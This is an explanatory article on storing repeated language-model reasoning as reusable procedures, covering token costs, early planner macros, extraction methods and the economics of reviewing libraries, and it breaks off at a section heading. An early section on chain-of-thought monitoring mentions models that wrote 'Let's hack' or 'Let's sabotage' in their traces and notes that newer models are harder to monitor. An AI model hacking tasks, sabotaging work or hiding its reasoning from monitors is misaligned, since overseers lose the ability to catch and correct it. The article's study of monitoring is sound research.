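# Turning repeated AI reasoning into reusable procedures, and the difficulty of reviewing them

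## What is a reusable reasoning procedure?

A reusable reasoning procedure is a stored method for a step or task that a language model would otherwise work out afresh each time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Before answering a hard question, a current model writes out its working, often at length, and much of that working repeats what it wrote for earlier questions. For example, it may derive the formula for a geometric series in one problem and derive it again in the next.

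Different research groups call these procedures skills, behaviours, templates or macros. Most of the work on them is recent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the literature from April 2023 to April 2026. It also lists public platforms where anyone can get procedures for AI agents (models that act as well as write, by running programs or searching the web). The largest offers more than 700,000.

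### Tokens, traces and their cost

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The text a model writes while working toward an answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. An agent's trace also includes its actions and what it observed after each one.

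Traces can be much longer than answers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, one problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers pay the same rate for these tokens as for the answer, although OpenAI shows them only a summary of the trace, and only on request. OpenAI's *Pricing*, as of September 2026, lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million input tokens, and $1 per million input tokens kept from an earlier request. At those rates, 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1. A 50-token reminder in the input costs 0.05 cents, and if it spares the model 500 tokens of reasoning, it saves 2.5 cents, fifty times its price. Savings like this make up most of the economic case for procedures.

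Long traces are expensive, and they are also slow because a model generates output one token at a time, much more slowly than it reads input. The trace also takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) argues for procedures partly because a model that uses its window for familiar steps has less room to explore the unfamiliar part of a problem.

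### Why people read the traces

Models write out their reasoning mainly because they get more answers right when they do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why the writing matters. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top of the stack can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token on the next pass. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

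*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that another model can also read the written reasoning and flag what looks wrong. Korbak and colleagues give examples of misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI already reads traces this way to catch misbehaviour, including in agents that work inside the company.

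The faithfulness of a reasoning trace is how well it reflects what determines the model's answers. Its monitorability is how well an observer who reads only the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating. Guan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not completely faithful, because it leaves out a step of the computation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. An incomplete trace can therefore be good enough to check, provided that the reader can fill the gaps correctly.

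Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list other conditions for monitoring a model through its reasoning trace. The trace must exist, be necessary for hard reasoning, be readable by people, and match the computation. The monitor must catch the harm, and the trace must give the monitor information that it could not get from the model's actions alone. Some of these conditions are weakening. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. OpenAI's researchers conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Procedures that shorten traces therefore shorten a record that was already becoming less informative for other reasons.

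### A problem with two dice

Throw two fair six-sided dice and multiply the numbers. What is the chance that the product is a multiple of 5?

The only multiple of 5 on a die is 5 itself, so the product is a multiple of 5 exactly when at least one die shows a 5. The dice can land in 36 equally likely ways. The first die shows a 5 in six of them and the second die shows a 5 in six of them, which suggests 12/36. But those two groups overlap. The throw in which both dice show a 5 belongs to each, so the sum has counted it twice, and the right answer is 6/36 + 6/36 − 1/36 = 11/36. (As a check, neither die shows a 5 in 5 × 5 = 25 of the 36 throws, which leaves 11.)

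A model without a stored procedure has to notice the overlap itself. Didolkar and colleagues print part of a model's working on this problem, done with a set of stored procedures available. One of them is the general rule for adding the cases and subtracting the overlap, which mathematicians call inclusion–exclusion: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The model sets out the two cases, raises the possibility that adding them would count the double 5 twice, and then names the stored rule and applies it. In that instance, the rule seems to have confirmed the model's idea rather than supplied it.

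A faulty version of the entry might read only "add the cases". A model that followed it would get 12/36, or a third. The true answer is a little under a third, so a rough check for plausibility would miss the error. The faulty rule also gives correct answers to many other questions. For example, the chance that the two dice total either 2 or 12 is 1/36 + 1/36, because no throw can do both. Adding the cases works when they cannot happen together, but the faulty entry leaves out that condition.

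Zhou and colleagues call a reusable procedure a skill. They define it as a bundle of a main document of instructions, any supporting resources such as reference texts or scripts, and a trigger, meaning the conditions under which the procedure applies. For the dice rule, the instruction is the formula, a resource might be a short program that lists all 36 throws, and the trigger is something like "when a question asks for the chance that at least one of two things happens". The trigger distinguishes a procedure from a bare tool such as a calculator, which can add any two fractions but contains no guidance on whether to add them.

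A procedure is also different from a saved answer. Storing "11/36" would help only with the same question, while the rule also gives the chance of drawing a heart or a king from a deck of cards, 13/52 + 4/52 − 1/52. Procedures are harder to distinguish from plain facts. One of the example entries that Didolkar and colleagues give their model is the formula for the area of a circle, which most people would call a fact. The distinction matters little, since a wrong formula and a wrong method cause the same kind of harm when a model relies on them.

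### The life of a procedure

Making a reusable procedure begins with running a model on many problems and keeping the traces it writes. The choice of which traces to keep matters. In one of their experiments, Didolkar and colleagues used every trace, including those that ended in a wrong answer. Keeping only traces with right answers is a natural precaution, but it can still let invalid reasoning through. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, more often on harder problems, even though nothing in the set-up gave the model a reason to disguise its working.

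The next step is extraction, which turns one or more traces into a general instruction. Usually a model does this too, by rereading the trace and writing down whatever seems likely to help again. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) describes the approach as doing compute-intensive exploration once so that every later request can reuse the result with little computation. However, extraction can turn a correct trace into a faulty procedure. The trace for "a total of 2 or 12" has correct arithmetic and a correct answer, but a model that summarises it as "to find the chance of either case, add the cases" has dropped the condition that made the addition valid. Zhou and colleagues list this weakness as an open problem in the field, with many methods producing a plausible procedure but a poor statement of when to use it.

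The new entry then goes into a library, the collection of stored procedures that a model can draw on. Storage takes four main forms:

- Written instructions are sentences that the model reads along with the question, such as "add the cases and subtract the overlap".
- Program code is a script that the model runs, for instance one that lists all 36 throws and counts those that qualify.
- Special tokens are new units added to a model's vocabulary, each standing for a phrase that it writes often, as in *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), where recurring phrases such as "let us verify" shrink to one token.
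- The model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, can absorb a procedure through further training (fine-tuning), after which the model may use the rule with no reminder in front of it.

For the written and coded forms, the system must find the right entry when a new problem arrives, a step called retrieval. Some systems match by topic and others by similarity of meaning. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) built a store of 32 million short entries that a model consults in the middle of its reasoning. The entry closest in meaning may not be the one that applies. A search for "dice" and "probability" could easily return both the rule for overlapping cases and the rule for separate ones, and the model would have to choose.

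The model then either uses what it has received or ignores it. If it applies the sound rule to the dice, it can reach 11/36 almost directly.

The last stage is revision or deletion. Ideally, a person or an automatic test finds that "add the cases" fails when cases overlap, and either repairs its trigger or removes it. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing systems are much better at adding procedures than at safely rewriting or deleting them, so libraries tend to grow and flawed entries tend to stay. They also warn that the stages depend on one another. A vague trigger written at extraction leads to a bad match at retrieval, and then to a wrong answer that looks like a failure of reasoning.

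### Opacity and entrenchment

Reusable procedures raise two separate concerns. A person may be unable to tell what a procedure does or when a model used it, which makes it opaque. Reuse can also entrench an error, making it last longer than a one-off mistake would.

A procedure can be opaque because people can't read it or because they can't tell when the model used it. A rule stored in the model's weights has no text, so a person can only infer what it does from the model's behaviour. A rule in a plain English library is easy to read, but if the trace never mentions it, nobody can tell whether it affected a given answer. A short trace can still be clear. "By inclusion–exclusion, 11/36" is enough for a reader who knows the rule, just as the long multiplication was. But a trace is hard to check if it cites a library entry only by a name such as "combine cases". To find out whether a wrong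 answer of 12/36 came from the rule or from a mistake in applying it, the reader needs the entry's text as it was at the time.

Entrenchment concerns how errors are distributed. Suppose that a model without a library misses the overlap in one of every twenty dice problems. Over 1,000 such problems it gets about 50 wrong, roughly at random, and asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of those errors. If the same model has the faulty rule and always follows it, it gets all 1,000 wrong in the same way, and asking again doesn't help because the repeated answers agree. Real models will fall somewhere between these cases. The model in the printed dice example showed caution about double-counting before it named the rule for overlapping cases, and a model like that might well reject a bad instruction.

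Either problem can occur without the other. The rule "Add the cases", written in plain English, may be entrenched without being opaque, and anyone who reads the entry closely can delete it. A correct rule in the weights is opaque but doesn't harm the answers. If a faulty rule gets into the weights, there is no entry to delete, so the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

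## Which repeated procedures are worth storing?

A procedure is worth storing only if it saves more work than it takes to store, find and try. People who built planning programs between the 1970s and the 1990s repeatedly found that a program could learn correct procedures from its own experience and get slower as a result, which they called the utility problem. Their tests for deciding what to keep also apply to language models, but they do little to address incorrect procedures.

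### Macros in a robot planner

Given a list of possible actions, a planning program searches for a sequence that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote one called STRIPS for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. At first it solved every problem from scratch. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) gave it a way to save its plans.

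After finding a plan, the new version replaced the particular objects in it with blanks, so that a plan for pushing box 1 up to box 2 became a plan for pushing any box up to any other. It also worked out which conditions had to hold at the start for the whole sequence to succeed. The result, called a macro-operator or macro, was a sequence of basic actions that the planner could choose as a single step.

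Fikes and his co-authors ran a series of five problems in a model of seven rooms and eight doors, with and without macros. The table gives the total time in minutes and seconds, with the number of search-tree nodes (roughly, the points the program had to consider) in brackets.

| Problem | Without macros | With macros |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then go next door | 3:05 (10) | 3:05 (10) |
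| 2. The same with other boxes, starting one room away | 9:42 (33) | 3:54 (9) |
| 3. Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 7:03 (22) | 6:34 (14) |
| 4. Go next door and push three boxes together | 14:09 (51) | 4:37 (9) |
| 5. Cross into a fourth room and push together two pairs of boxes | no solution | 9:13 (14) |

The first four problems took about 34 minutes without macros and 18 with them. The fifth needed a plan of 11 actions, which STRIPS could not find without macros. The gains were uneven, and macros saved only 29 seconds on the third problem. The researchers designed the series to show the different ways of using a macro, with each problem building on earlier ones, so the table provides evidence that macros can help a great deal but little evidence of how often they would.

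STRIPS deleted a macro once a longer one contained it. Little was lost, because the planner could also use parts of a stored plan. After five problems, only two macros remained. Fikes and colleagues did not expect this to be enough, and warned that any system that learns plans must also forget some or risk "being swamped by an ever-increasing repertoire of stored plans". They suggested counting how often the planner used each macro and discarding the rarely used ones, but had not tried it.

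They also noticed that a long macro's trigger accumulates the conditions of all its steps, and that checking every one could be too much for the program. So they proposed leaving out minor conditions, such as a door being open, because the robot could open the door when it got there. A shorter trigger is easier to check but will sometimes be wrong.

### How one more macro can hurt

Suppose a planner has three possible moves at every point and the solution takes 12 moves. An exhaustive search covers 3^12 = 531,441 sequences of that length. Adding a macro that never helps gives the planner four choices at each point, which raises the total to 4^12 = 16,777,216, about 32 times as many. A second useless macro raises it to 5^12, or about 244 million. The search grows even if both macros are correct, because the planner still has to try them at every point.

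If the macro replaces three moves and four uses of it solve the problem, the planner makes only four choices, which gives 4^4 = 256 possible sequences. Using the macro once shortens the solution to ten choices, but 4^10 is 1,048,576, about twice as many sequences as with no macro. Using it twice shortens the solution to eight choices and 65,536 sequences, about an eighth of the original number. So this macro is worth storing only if it is used at least twice in a 12-step solution.

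Real planners have some guidance and rarely try everything, so the effect is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, but in the same direction. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, warn that the extra options can severely slow a problem solver, and they argue for being selective about which macros to acquire and when to use them. Dyer (1994), in *Searching for Plans Using a Hierarchy of Learned Macros and Selective Reuse*, identifies three drawbacks of macros: they widen the search, the planner spends time looking through its library, and a wrong macro leaves the planner further off course than a single wrong move would, because a macro is a bigger step.

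Some problems suit macros very well. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) uses Rubik's Cube, where almost any single turn disturbs the part already solved. A sequence of turns that moves a few pieces and puts everything else back is valuable because no basic move does the same thing.

A system can limit which procedures it stores or which it retrieves. Most early researchers limited storage. Dyer objects that this may discard a plan that a later problem needs, so he limits retrieval instead. His planner considers at most one stored plan for a problem or part of a problem, and only if using it would create no further work. Current libraries for language models also tend to be selective at retrieval. The one Wu and colleagues built, for example, depends far more on good retrieval than on a strict test of what to store.

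### Chunking and PRODIGY

Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s, stored new rules without checking whether they were worth storing. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes its learning method, called chunking. When Soar cannot decide what to do next, it creates a subgoal and works on that. Once it has a result, it writes a new rule linking the facts it used to that result. When those facts recur, the rule supplies the result directly.

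A rule like this can also lead to worse answers. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect* that a program with a ready answer may miss a better one that it could have found with its original knowledge. Such a rule would still pass a test that measured only speed.

Steven Minton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had his programs evaluate each procedure before storing it. *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) describes his planner MORRIS, which kept a piece of a plan if it used the piece often or if the piece helped with a difficult subproblem. Its successor, PRODIGY, learned rules about which option to choose or avoid. For example, if the goal is to have toy block A on B and B on C, the planner should put B on C first, because otherwise it has to take A off again.

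Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the principle behind PRODIGY's choices: the benefits of applying a rule, added up over time, must outweigh the costs of testing whether it applies. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give the formula:

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of testing whether it applies

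Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, and it applies in 5% of the cases where the program tests it. The average saving is 10 milliseconds per test. If a test takes 12 milliseconds, the program loses an average of 2 milliseconds each time it tests the rule, even though the rule is correct and saves a lot when it applies. If someone simplifies the rule's conditions so that a test takes 6 milliseconds, the program gains an average of 4 milliseconds per test.

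PRODIGY first estimated a rule's value from the single problem that had produced it. It added the rule if the time saved on that problem exceeded the time spent testing whether the rule applied. It then kept timing the rule on later problems and dropped it if the total time spent testing exceeded the total time saved.

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, on a robot-and-rooms world like that of STRIPS, and on scheduling jobs in a workshop. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's 1988 book, reports that the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. Learning rules beat learning macros in two of the three domains. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. Most of the useful ones came from dead ends and from goals that interfered with each other, and comparatively few came from successes.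 This counts against methods that extract procedures only from successful traces, although Zito-Wolf suspects that the result partly reflects how PRODIGY picked its examples.

Zito-Wolf also objects that the domains were simple and that Minton deliberately ordered the training problems from easy to hard because the learning was sensitive to their order. The data also did not clearly show the rules' advantage growing sharply on bigger problems, as it should have if the rules narrowed the search at each step.

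*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, a 1990 paper by Oren Etzioni, one of Minton's co-authors, explains part of the pattern. It argues that PRODIGY depended on explanations that are not recursive. An explanation of how to clear the bottom block of a tower is recursive, because it involves clearing the block above, and so on up the tower. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks may fit only towers of three, and a program that learns from towers of different heights collects a separate rule for each height.

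Gratch and DeJong (1992) found in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY's rules could make the planner up to ten times slower. They attributed this to PRODIGY estimating a rule's saving from one example and ignoring interactions between rules. If two rules steer the planner away from the same dead end, for example, only one of them saves anything, but PRODIGY could credit both.

While the planner worked as usual, their own system, COMPOSER, recorded the effort each new rule would have saved and the effort spent testing it, without letting the rule affect the search. It adopted a rule only when a statistical test gave enough confidence that the rule helped (they set the level at 90%). After each adoption, it discarded the statistics on the remaining candidates, because a rule's value depends on which other rules are already in use.

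Gratch and DeJong trained several systems on 100 problems in each of three domains, timed them on 100 others, and repeated the process eight times. COMPOSER did best in every domain. In one domain it did so by adopting no rules, because everything the other methods learned there did harm. A competing method with a stricter statistical test, however, adopted nothing within 100 problems and still had not done so when the researchers stopped at 10,000.

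Chaudhry and Holder tried the simpler alternative of keeping every rule learned from the first few training problems and then stopping. They built artificial domains of 24 facts and inference rules each and measured how much matching the program had to do. Where only one rule could achieve each goal, learned preferences only added matching, and the amount rose with every training problem. Where most goals had several candidate rules, performance peaked after fewer than five training problems and then deteriorated. This suggests that when to stop learning matters about as much as which rules to keep, though the evidence comes from small problems made for the experiment.

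None of these systems needed a person to check that the learned rules were true. PRODIGY proved its rules from a description of its domain, which Zito-Wolf notes must be complete and correct. Given such a description, the rules cannot be false, though using them may still waste time. STRIPS's macros were similarly protected because the program computed their conditions from its own proofs. A procedure that a language model writes after rereading its own trace comes with no such proof.

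### Choosing by compression

Researchers who wanted programs that learn to write programs used a different measure. They asked how much shorter a stored procedure makes everything else. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with some basic functions and a set of tasks. It writes programs that solve the tasks, looks for patterns that recur across its solutions, and turns a pattern into a new function if doing so reduces this total:

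size of the library + size of all the solutions, rewritten to use the library

The library's own size counts against it, so the system has no reason to store everything.

Several programs might each compute the chance that at least one of two independent events happens (neither event affects the chance of the other). If the events have chances x and y, the chance that both happen is x × y, so the rule from the dice problem becomes x + y − x × y.

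The expression has seven symbols. Storing it as a function f takes eight symbols, including the name, and each program that uses f then needs only three (f, x and y). With two such programs, storing f saves nothing, since both versions take 14 symbols. With five, writing out the expression each time takes 35 symbols, while using f takes 8 + 15 = 23.

Suppose some of these programs always involve a die, so x is 1/6. A dice function built from f would take four symbols to define (its name, f, 1/6 and y) and save one symbol per call, so it reduces the total length only if more than four programs use it. A function for x + y never reduces the total, because calling it takes three symbols, the same as writing out the sum. The real systems weight symbols by how predictable they are, but the trade-off is the same.

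DreamCoder's search for patterns was slow. In 2023, Matthew Bowers and colleagues introduced a faster method, Stitch, which starts with very general patterns and gradually makes them more specific. It stops refining a pattern when no more specific version could beat the best one found so far. They reported that Stitch ran a thousand to ten thousand times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries of similar or better quality.

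The functions these systems produce are hard to read, because each gets an arbitrary label such as "fn_12" and a person has to work out from the code what it does. In 2024 Gabriel Grand and colleagues combined Stitch with a language model in a system called LILO. The model writes a name and a short description for each function, based on examples of its use. This made the libraries easier for people to read. It also improved the system's performance, because the language model that wrote the programs made better use of functions when their purpose was clear.

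The compression score only counts symbols, so it cannot detect a wrong name. It also does not account for triggers. The function f is valid only for independent events. If someone uses it for the chance that two dice total either 2 or 12, it returns 71/1,296, when the true answer is 72/1,296. Few people would notice the difference, and the eight symbols of f do not show that the events must be independent. A good description might mention this requirement, but the model writing it could leave it out.

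DreamCoder at least tests each solution against examples before compressing it, so its functions work on the cases they came from. Libraries of written procedures have mostly adopted looser standards, and in many of them a language model decides what looks reusable. Today's libraries also tend to grow, whereas the older PRODIGY discarded about four rules in five. The clearest remaining use of compression is in the special tokens of *Shorthand for Thought*.

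### A break-even calculation for language models

A language model does not try every sequence of moves, so one useless entry will not multiply its work by 32. Its costs are easier to add up. A procedure saves tokens when it helps, wastes them when it sends the model in the wrong direction, and takes up room in the prompt every time. Averaged over all uses:

net saving per use = (chance it helps × tokens saved) − (chance it misleads × tokens wasted) − cost of reading it

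The figures below are invented, and the savings in practice depend on the method.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Output tokens saved when the procedure helps | 1,500 |
| Share of uses in which it helps | 60% |
| Output tokens wasted when it misleads | 2,000 |
| Share of uses in which it misleads | 10% |
| Cost of reading it, in output tokens | 60 |
| Cost of extracting it, in output tokens | 20,000 |
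| Human review | 10 minutes at $60 an hour |
| Price of output tokens | $10 per million |

The procedure saves 1,500 tokens in 60% of uses, wastes 2,000 in 10%, and makes no difference in the remaining 30%. OpenAI charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, so reading a 300-token entry would cost as much as 60 output tokens. The net saving per use is 0.6 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 2,000 − 60 = 640 tokens.

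Extracting the procedure takes 20,000 tokens and each use saves 640, so the savings exceed the tokens spent on extraction by the 32nd use. A ten-minute human review costs $10, which is fifty times the cost of extraction and would buy a million output tokens. The procedure needs about 1,560 uses to save that much.

The number of uses needed to break even depends heavily on the assumptions. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens, the savings cover the review after about 313 uses. At $1 per million, it takes more than 15,000. Review therefore becomes harder to justify financially as models get cheaper, even though the reviewer's work is the same. A poor trigger can have as large an effect. If the system keeps offering the procedure for unsuitable problems and it helps in only 20% of uses, the net saving drops to 300 − 200 − 60 = 40 tokens per use. It then takes 500 uses to recoup extraction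 and 25,000 to recoup review.

Nobody knows the 60% and the 10% in advance, either. The direct way to measure them is to run the model on the same problems with and without the procedure. If a trace averages 5,000 tokens, running 100 problems both ways uses a million tokens, or $10, the same price as the human review. COMPOSER tested candidate rules during ordinary work, partly to avoid the similar expense of solving each problem again for every rule.

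### Who would pay for a review

After 1,560 uses, a procedure has saved enough to cover the $10 cost of its review. That doesn't show the review was worth buying, because the procedure saves 640 tokens per use whether or not anyone reviews it. A company that considers only its own costs will pay for a review only if it prevents more than $10 in losses.

The formula above undercounts those losses because it includes only the 2,000 tokens that a misleading procedure wastes before the model recovers. Sometimes the model won't recover and will give a wrong answer. If that happens in one use in a hundred, and each wrong answer costs more than 64 cents to correct, the losses cancel the whole saving.

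Suppose that one procedure in 20 has a serious fault, that a reviewer catches four faults out of five, and that a faulty procedure produces a wrong answer in 2% of its uses. If a wrong answer costs $1, reviewing a procedure avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.02 × $1 = $0.0008 per use, so it takes 12,500 uses to recover $10. If a wrong answer costs $100, it takes 125 uses. On these assumptions, a procedure for formatting reports will probably go unreviewed, while one for checking drug doses should be reviewed almost immediately.

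That holds only if the owner of the library bears the loss. If customers bear it, or if nobody traces the wrong answer back to the procedure, the owner won't count the $100, and the review still won't seem worth its cost.

How uses are spread across procedures also matters. Suppose a library of 1,000 procedures is used 100,000 times in all. Each use saves 640 tokens, for a total saving of $640, and extracting the procedures cost $200. Reviewing all of them would cost $10,000 and take one person about four working weeks. If ten popular procedures account for half of the uses, reviewing only those costs $100 against savings of $320, so a sensible owner might pay for those ten reviews and skip the other 990. Half of the library's uses would then rely on procedures that nobody had read. Some of the unread procedures would be the rarely used but important kind that MORRIS kept because they helped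 with hard problems.

The incentive to check procedures is even weaker on public platforms. Someone who downloads a procedure and uses it 20 times has no reason to spend $10 on checking it. All the users together might have good reason to, but each can wait for someone else to do it. The platform could pay instead, but the largest has about 700,000 procedures, and a single ten-minute reading of each would cost over $7 million. It would have to pay again as authors changed their procedures.

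A review by a second model might use 20,000 tokens and cost 20 cents, which the procedure would save in another 32 uses. Because human review costs fifty times as much, most companies that check their libraries at all will be tempted to have a model do it, quite possibly the same model that wrote the procedures.

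## How are written procedures extracted from reasoning traces?

A language model that extracts procedures has no proof to rely on, so the result depends heavily on which traces it rereads and whether it has information about which ones reached the right answer.

*Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early extraction method. After each solved problem, the system prompts the model to name the problem type, outline the general solution steps, and propose a template for similar problems. It stores the template in a library with a short description. For a new problem, the system finds the closest description by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. If the best match scores below a threshold (the researchers recommend 0.5 to 0.7), the system uses one of three general-purpose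 templates instead.

The same threshold controls what enters the library. The system rejects a new template if its description is too close to an existing one, on the assumption that the library already covers such problems. That keeps the library small, but the system does not check which template is better. If the first template for "at least one of two events" left out the overlap, the system would reject a later, correct one because the two descriptions match.

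### The behaviour handbook

Didolkar and colleagues published their method in September 2025. They call a procedure a behaviour, and the library a behaviour handbook. Their extracting model is R1-Llama-70B, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length. It works through three prompts for each question:

1. Solve. The model reasons step by step and gives an answer.
2. Reflect. The model rereads the question and its own solution. The prompt asks whether the answer and the steps are correct, which behaviours would have shortened the solution or prevented an error, and which new ones might help with similar problems.
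3. Emit. The model turns all of this into a list of names, each with a one-line instruction.

One of the resulting entries is the rule from the dice problem:

*behavior_inclusion_exclusion_principle*: Use P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B) to avoid double-counting.

The symbols ∪ and ∩ stand for "or" and "and". The entry has no separate trigger and doesn't need one, because the formula holds for any two events. Other rules need a condition, which has to fit into the same line. For instance, one entry on counting is to multiply the number of choices for each independent step, where the word "independent" is the only statement of the condition.

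Extracted procedures sometimes omit the condition under which they apply. One entry reads "Always check that remainders from different moduli are distinct", meaning that a number should leave different remainders when divided by different numbers. This is not generally true, since 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 2 or 3. The entry probably comes from a 2023 competition question about numbers with this property, in which case the model turned a condition of that question into general advice.

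Didolkar and colleagues built two handbooks for mathematics problems. The first contains 785 behaviours drawn from 1,000 training questions in MATH, a collection of competition-style problems sorted into seven topics. For a new question, the system retrieves behaviours from the same topic. The second handbook draws on 60 questions from the 2022 and 2023 editions of AIME, a harder American school competition. The model wrote 16 traces for each question, which yielded 1,457 behaviours, about 24 per question. AIME questions have no topic labels, so the system compares embeddings and gives the model the 40 closest behaviours.

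The researchers then tested R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B on other MATH questions and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. With behaviours in the prompt, the models used up to 46% fewer output tokens, with similar or better accuracy. When the token limit was above 8,192, the behaviours mostly shortened the output and had little effect on accuracy.

The 46% reduction does not include the cost of reading the behaviours. If each of the 40 entries takes about 40 tokens, they add 1,600 input tokens, which cost as much as 320 output tokens when output is five times as expensive. Shrinking a 5,000-token trace by 46% saves 2,300 output tokens, far more than the entries cost, but shrinking a 600-token trace saves only 276, which is less than they cost. Didolkar and colleagues point out that a provider can process the entries once and reuse the result. This suits the topic lists, because every counting question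 can start with the same text, but a search that picks 40 entries for each question will rarely produce the same list twice.

Some of the traces behind the MATH handbook are wrong. These can be useful, and the reflection prompt includes a question about what went wrong. But the model receives only the question and its own solution, not the correct answer, so it has to find its mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. The traces may contain many mistakes. When the researchers extracted behaviours from another set of problems to fine-tune other models, only 42.7% of the original traces agreed with the reference answers.

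At least one of the published entries is false. It gives the radius of a mixtilinear incircle, a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and also touches, from the inside, the larger circle through the triangle's three corners. If A is the angle between the two sides and R is the radius of the larger circle, the formula in the entry is:

R × sin²(A/2) / (1 + sin(A/2))

In an equilateral triangle, A/2 is 30° and its sine is 1/2, so the formula gives (R/4) / (3/2) = R/6. A circle of that radius touching both sides would have its centre R/3 from the corner, and so 2R/3 from the centre of the larger circle. It would reach at most 2R/3 + R/6 = 5R/6 from the larger circle's centre, so the two circles would not touch. The correct radius is 2R/3, four times as large. The false formula looks like any other textbook result, and few people would notice the error without working through an example.

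In a further experiment, the model extracted behaviours from 16 short attempts at an AIME question, then tried the question again with those behaviours in the prompt. In the baseline, the model reread one earlier attempt, criticised it and revised it. Accuracy was up to 10% higher with the behaviours, but the model also wrote more tokens. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts, because the behaviours drew on 16 and the revision on one.

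### Cards with triggers and warnings

The method in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (April 2026) first marks each trace right or wrong by comparing its answer with a reference or, for programming problems, by running the code against tests. A stronger model, Gemini Flash, then receives the question, the trace and the verdict, and writes a card with five fields. The card records the pattern that solved the problem if the trace succeeded, or the mistake and a way to avoid it if the trace failed. The system discards any card that lacks a field or copies details such as the answer.

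A card for the dice problem might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The question asks for the chance that at least one of two things happens. |
| Do | Add the two chances and subtract the chance that both happen. |
| Avoid | Adding the chances without asking whether both can happen. |
| Check | Work out the chance that neither happens. The two results should add up to 1. |
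| Risk | With three or more events, the formula needs further terms. |

The separate field makes the summarising model state when a procedure applies, though the model can still get this wrong. Checking against the answer key does not catch invalid reasoning that ends in a right answer.

The library for programming problems contains 42,564 cards drawn from 26,641 problems that two models attempted. Nearly three-quarters of the cards record successes, 6,451 describe failures, and 5,069 draw on cases where the two attempts differed, usually because one model succeeded and the other failed. PRODIGY's most useful rules came mainly from dead ends and conflicts, so the failure cards may be more useful than their small number suggests. The published tests do not compare the kinds of card.

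For mathematics, the system retrieves the one card whose keywords and original question share the most distinctive words with the new problem. For programming, it combines this word search with embeddings and retrieves five cards. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any card that does not apply.

The tests used 10,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems. The table shows accuracy without and with cards, and the change in cost, which includes the cost of reading the cards. Doubao is a family of models from ByteDance, and GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI.

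| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths cost | Coding accuracy | Coding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.8% → 95.5% | −17.5% | 72.0% → 71.7% | −14.8% |
| Doubao Seed | 95.1% → 94.9% | −53.8% | 63.6% → 64.4% | −6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% → 93.7% | −16.9% | 54.2% → 58.3% | +4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% → 61.4% | −6.9% | 22.0% → 24.4% | −6.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B cost more on programming problems because the five cards lengthened its prompt without shortening its output. But it solved more problems, so the cost per solved problem fell by about 3%.

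Much of Doubao's 53.8% saving on mathematics probably came from an instruction to be brief. Its standard prompt in those tests contained both a card and an instruction to use fewer than a set number of tokens. The programming prompts had no such instruction, and there Doubao saved only 6.0%, although it was a newer version and had five cards to read. In a separate comparison on 1,000 mathematics problems, adding a card left Doubao's average output unchanged at 2,240 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 95.9% to 95.5%.

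The cards may still have made brevity less harmful to accuracy. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell sharply when the researchers gave brevity instructions without cards, but it held up when they included the cards.

### How large a library has to be

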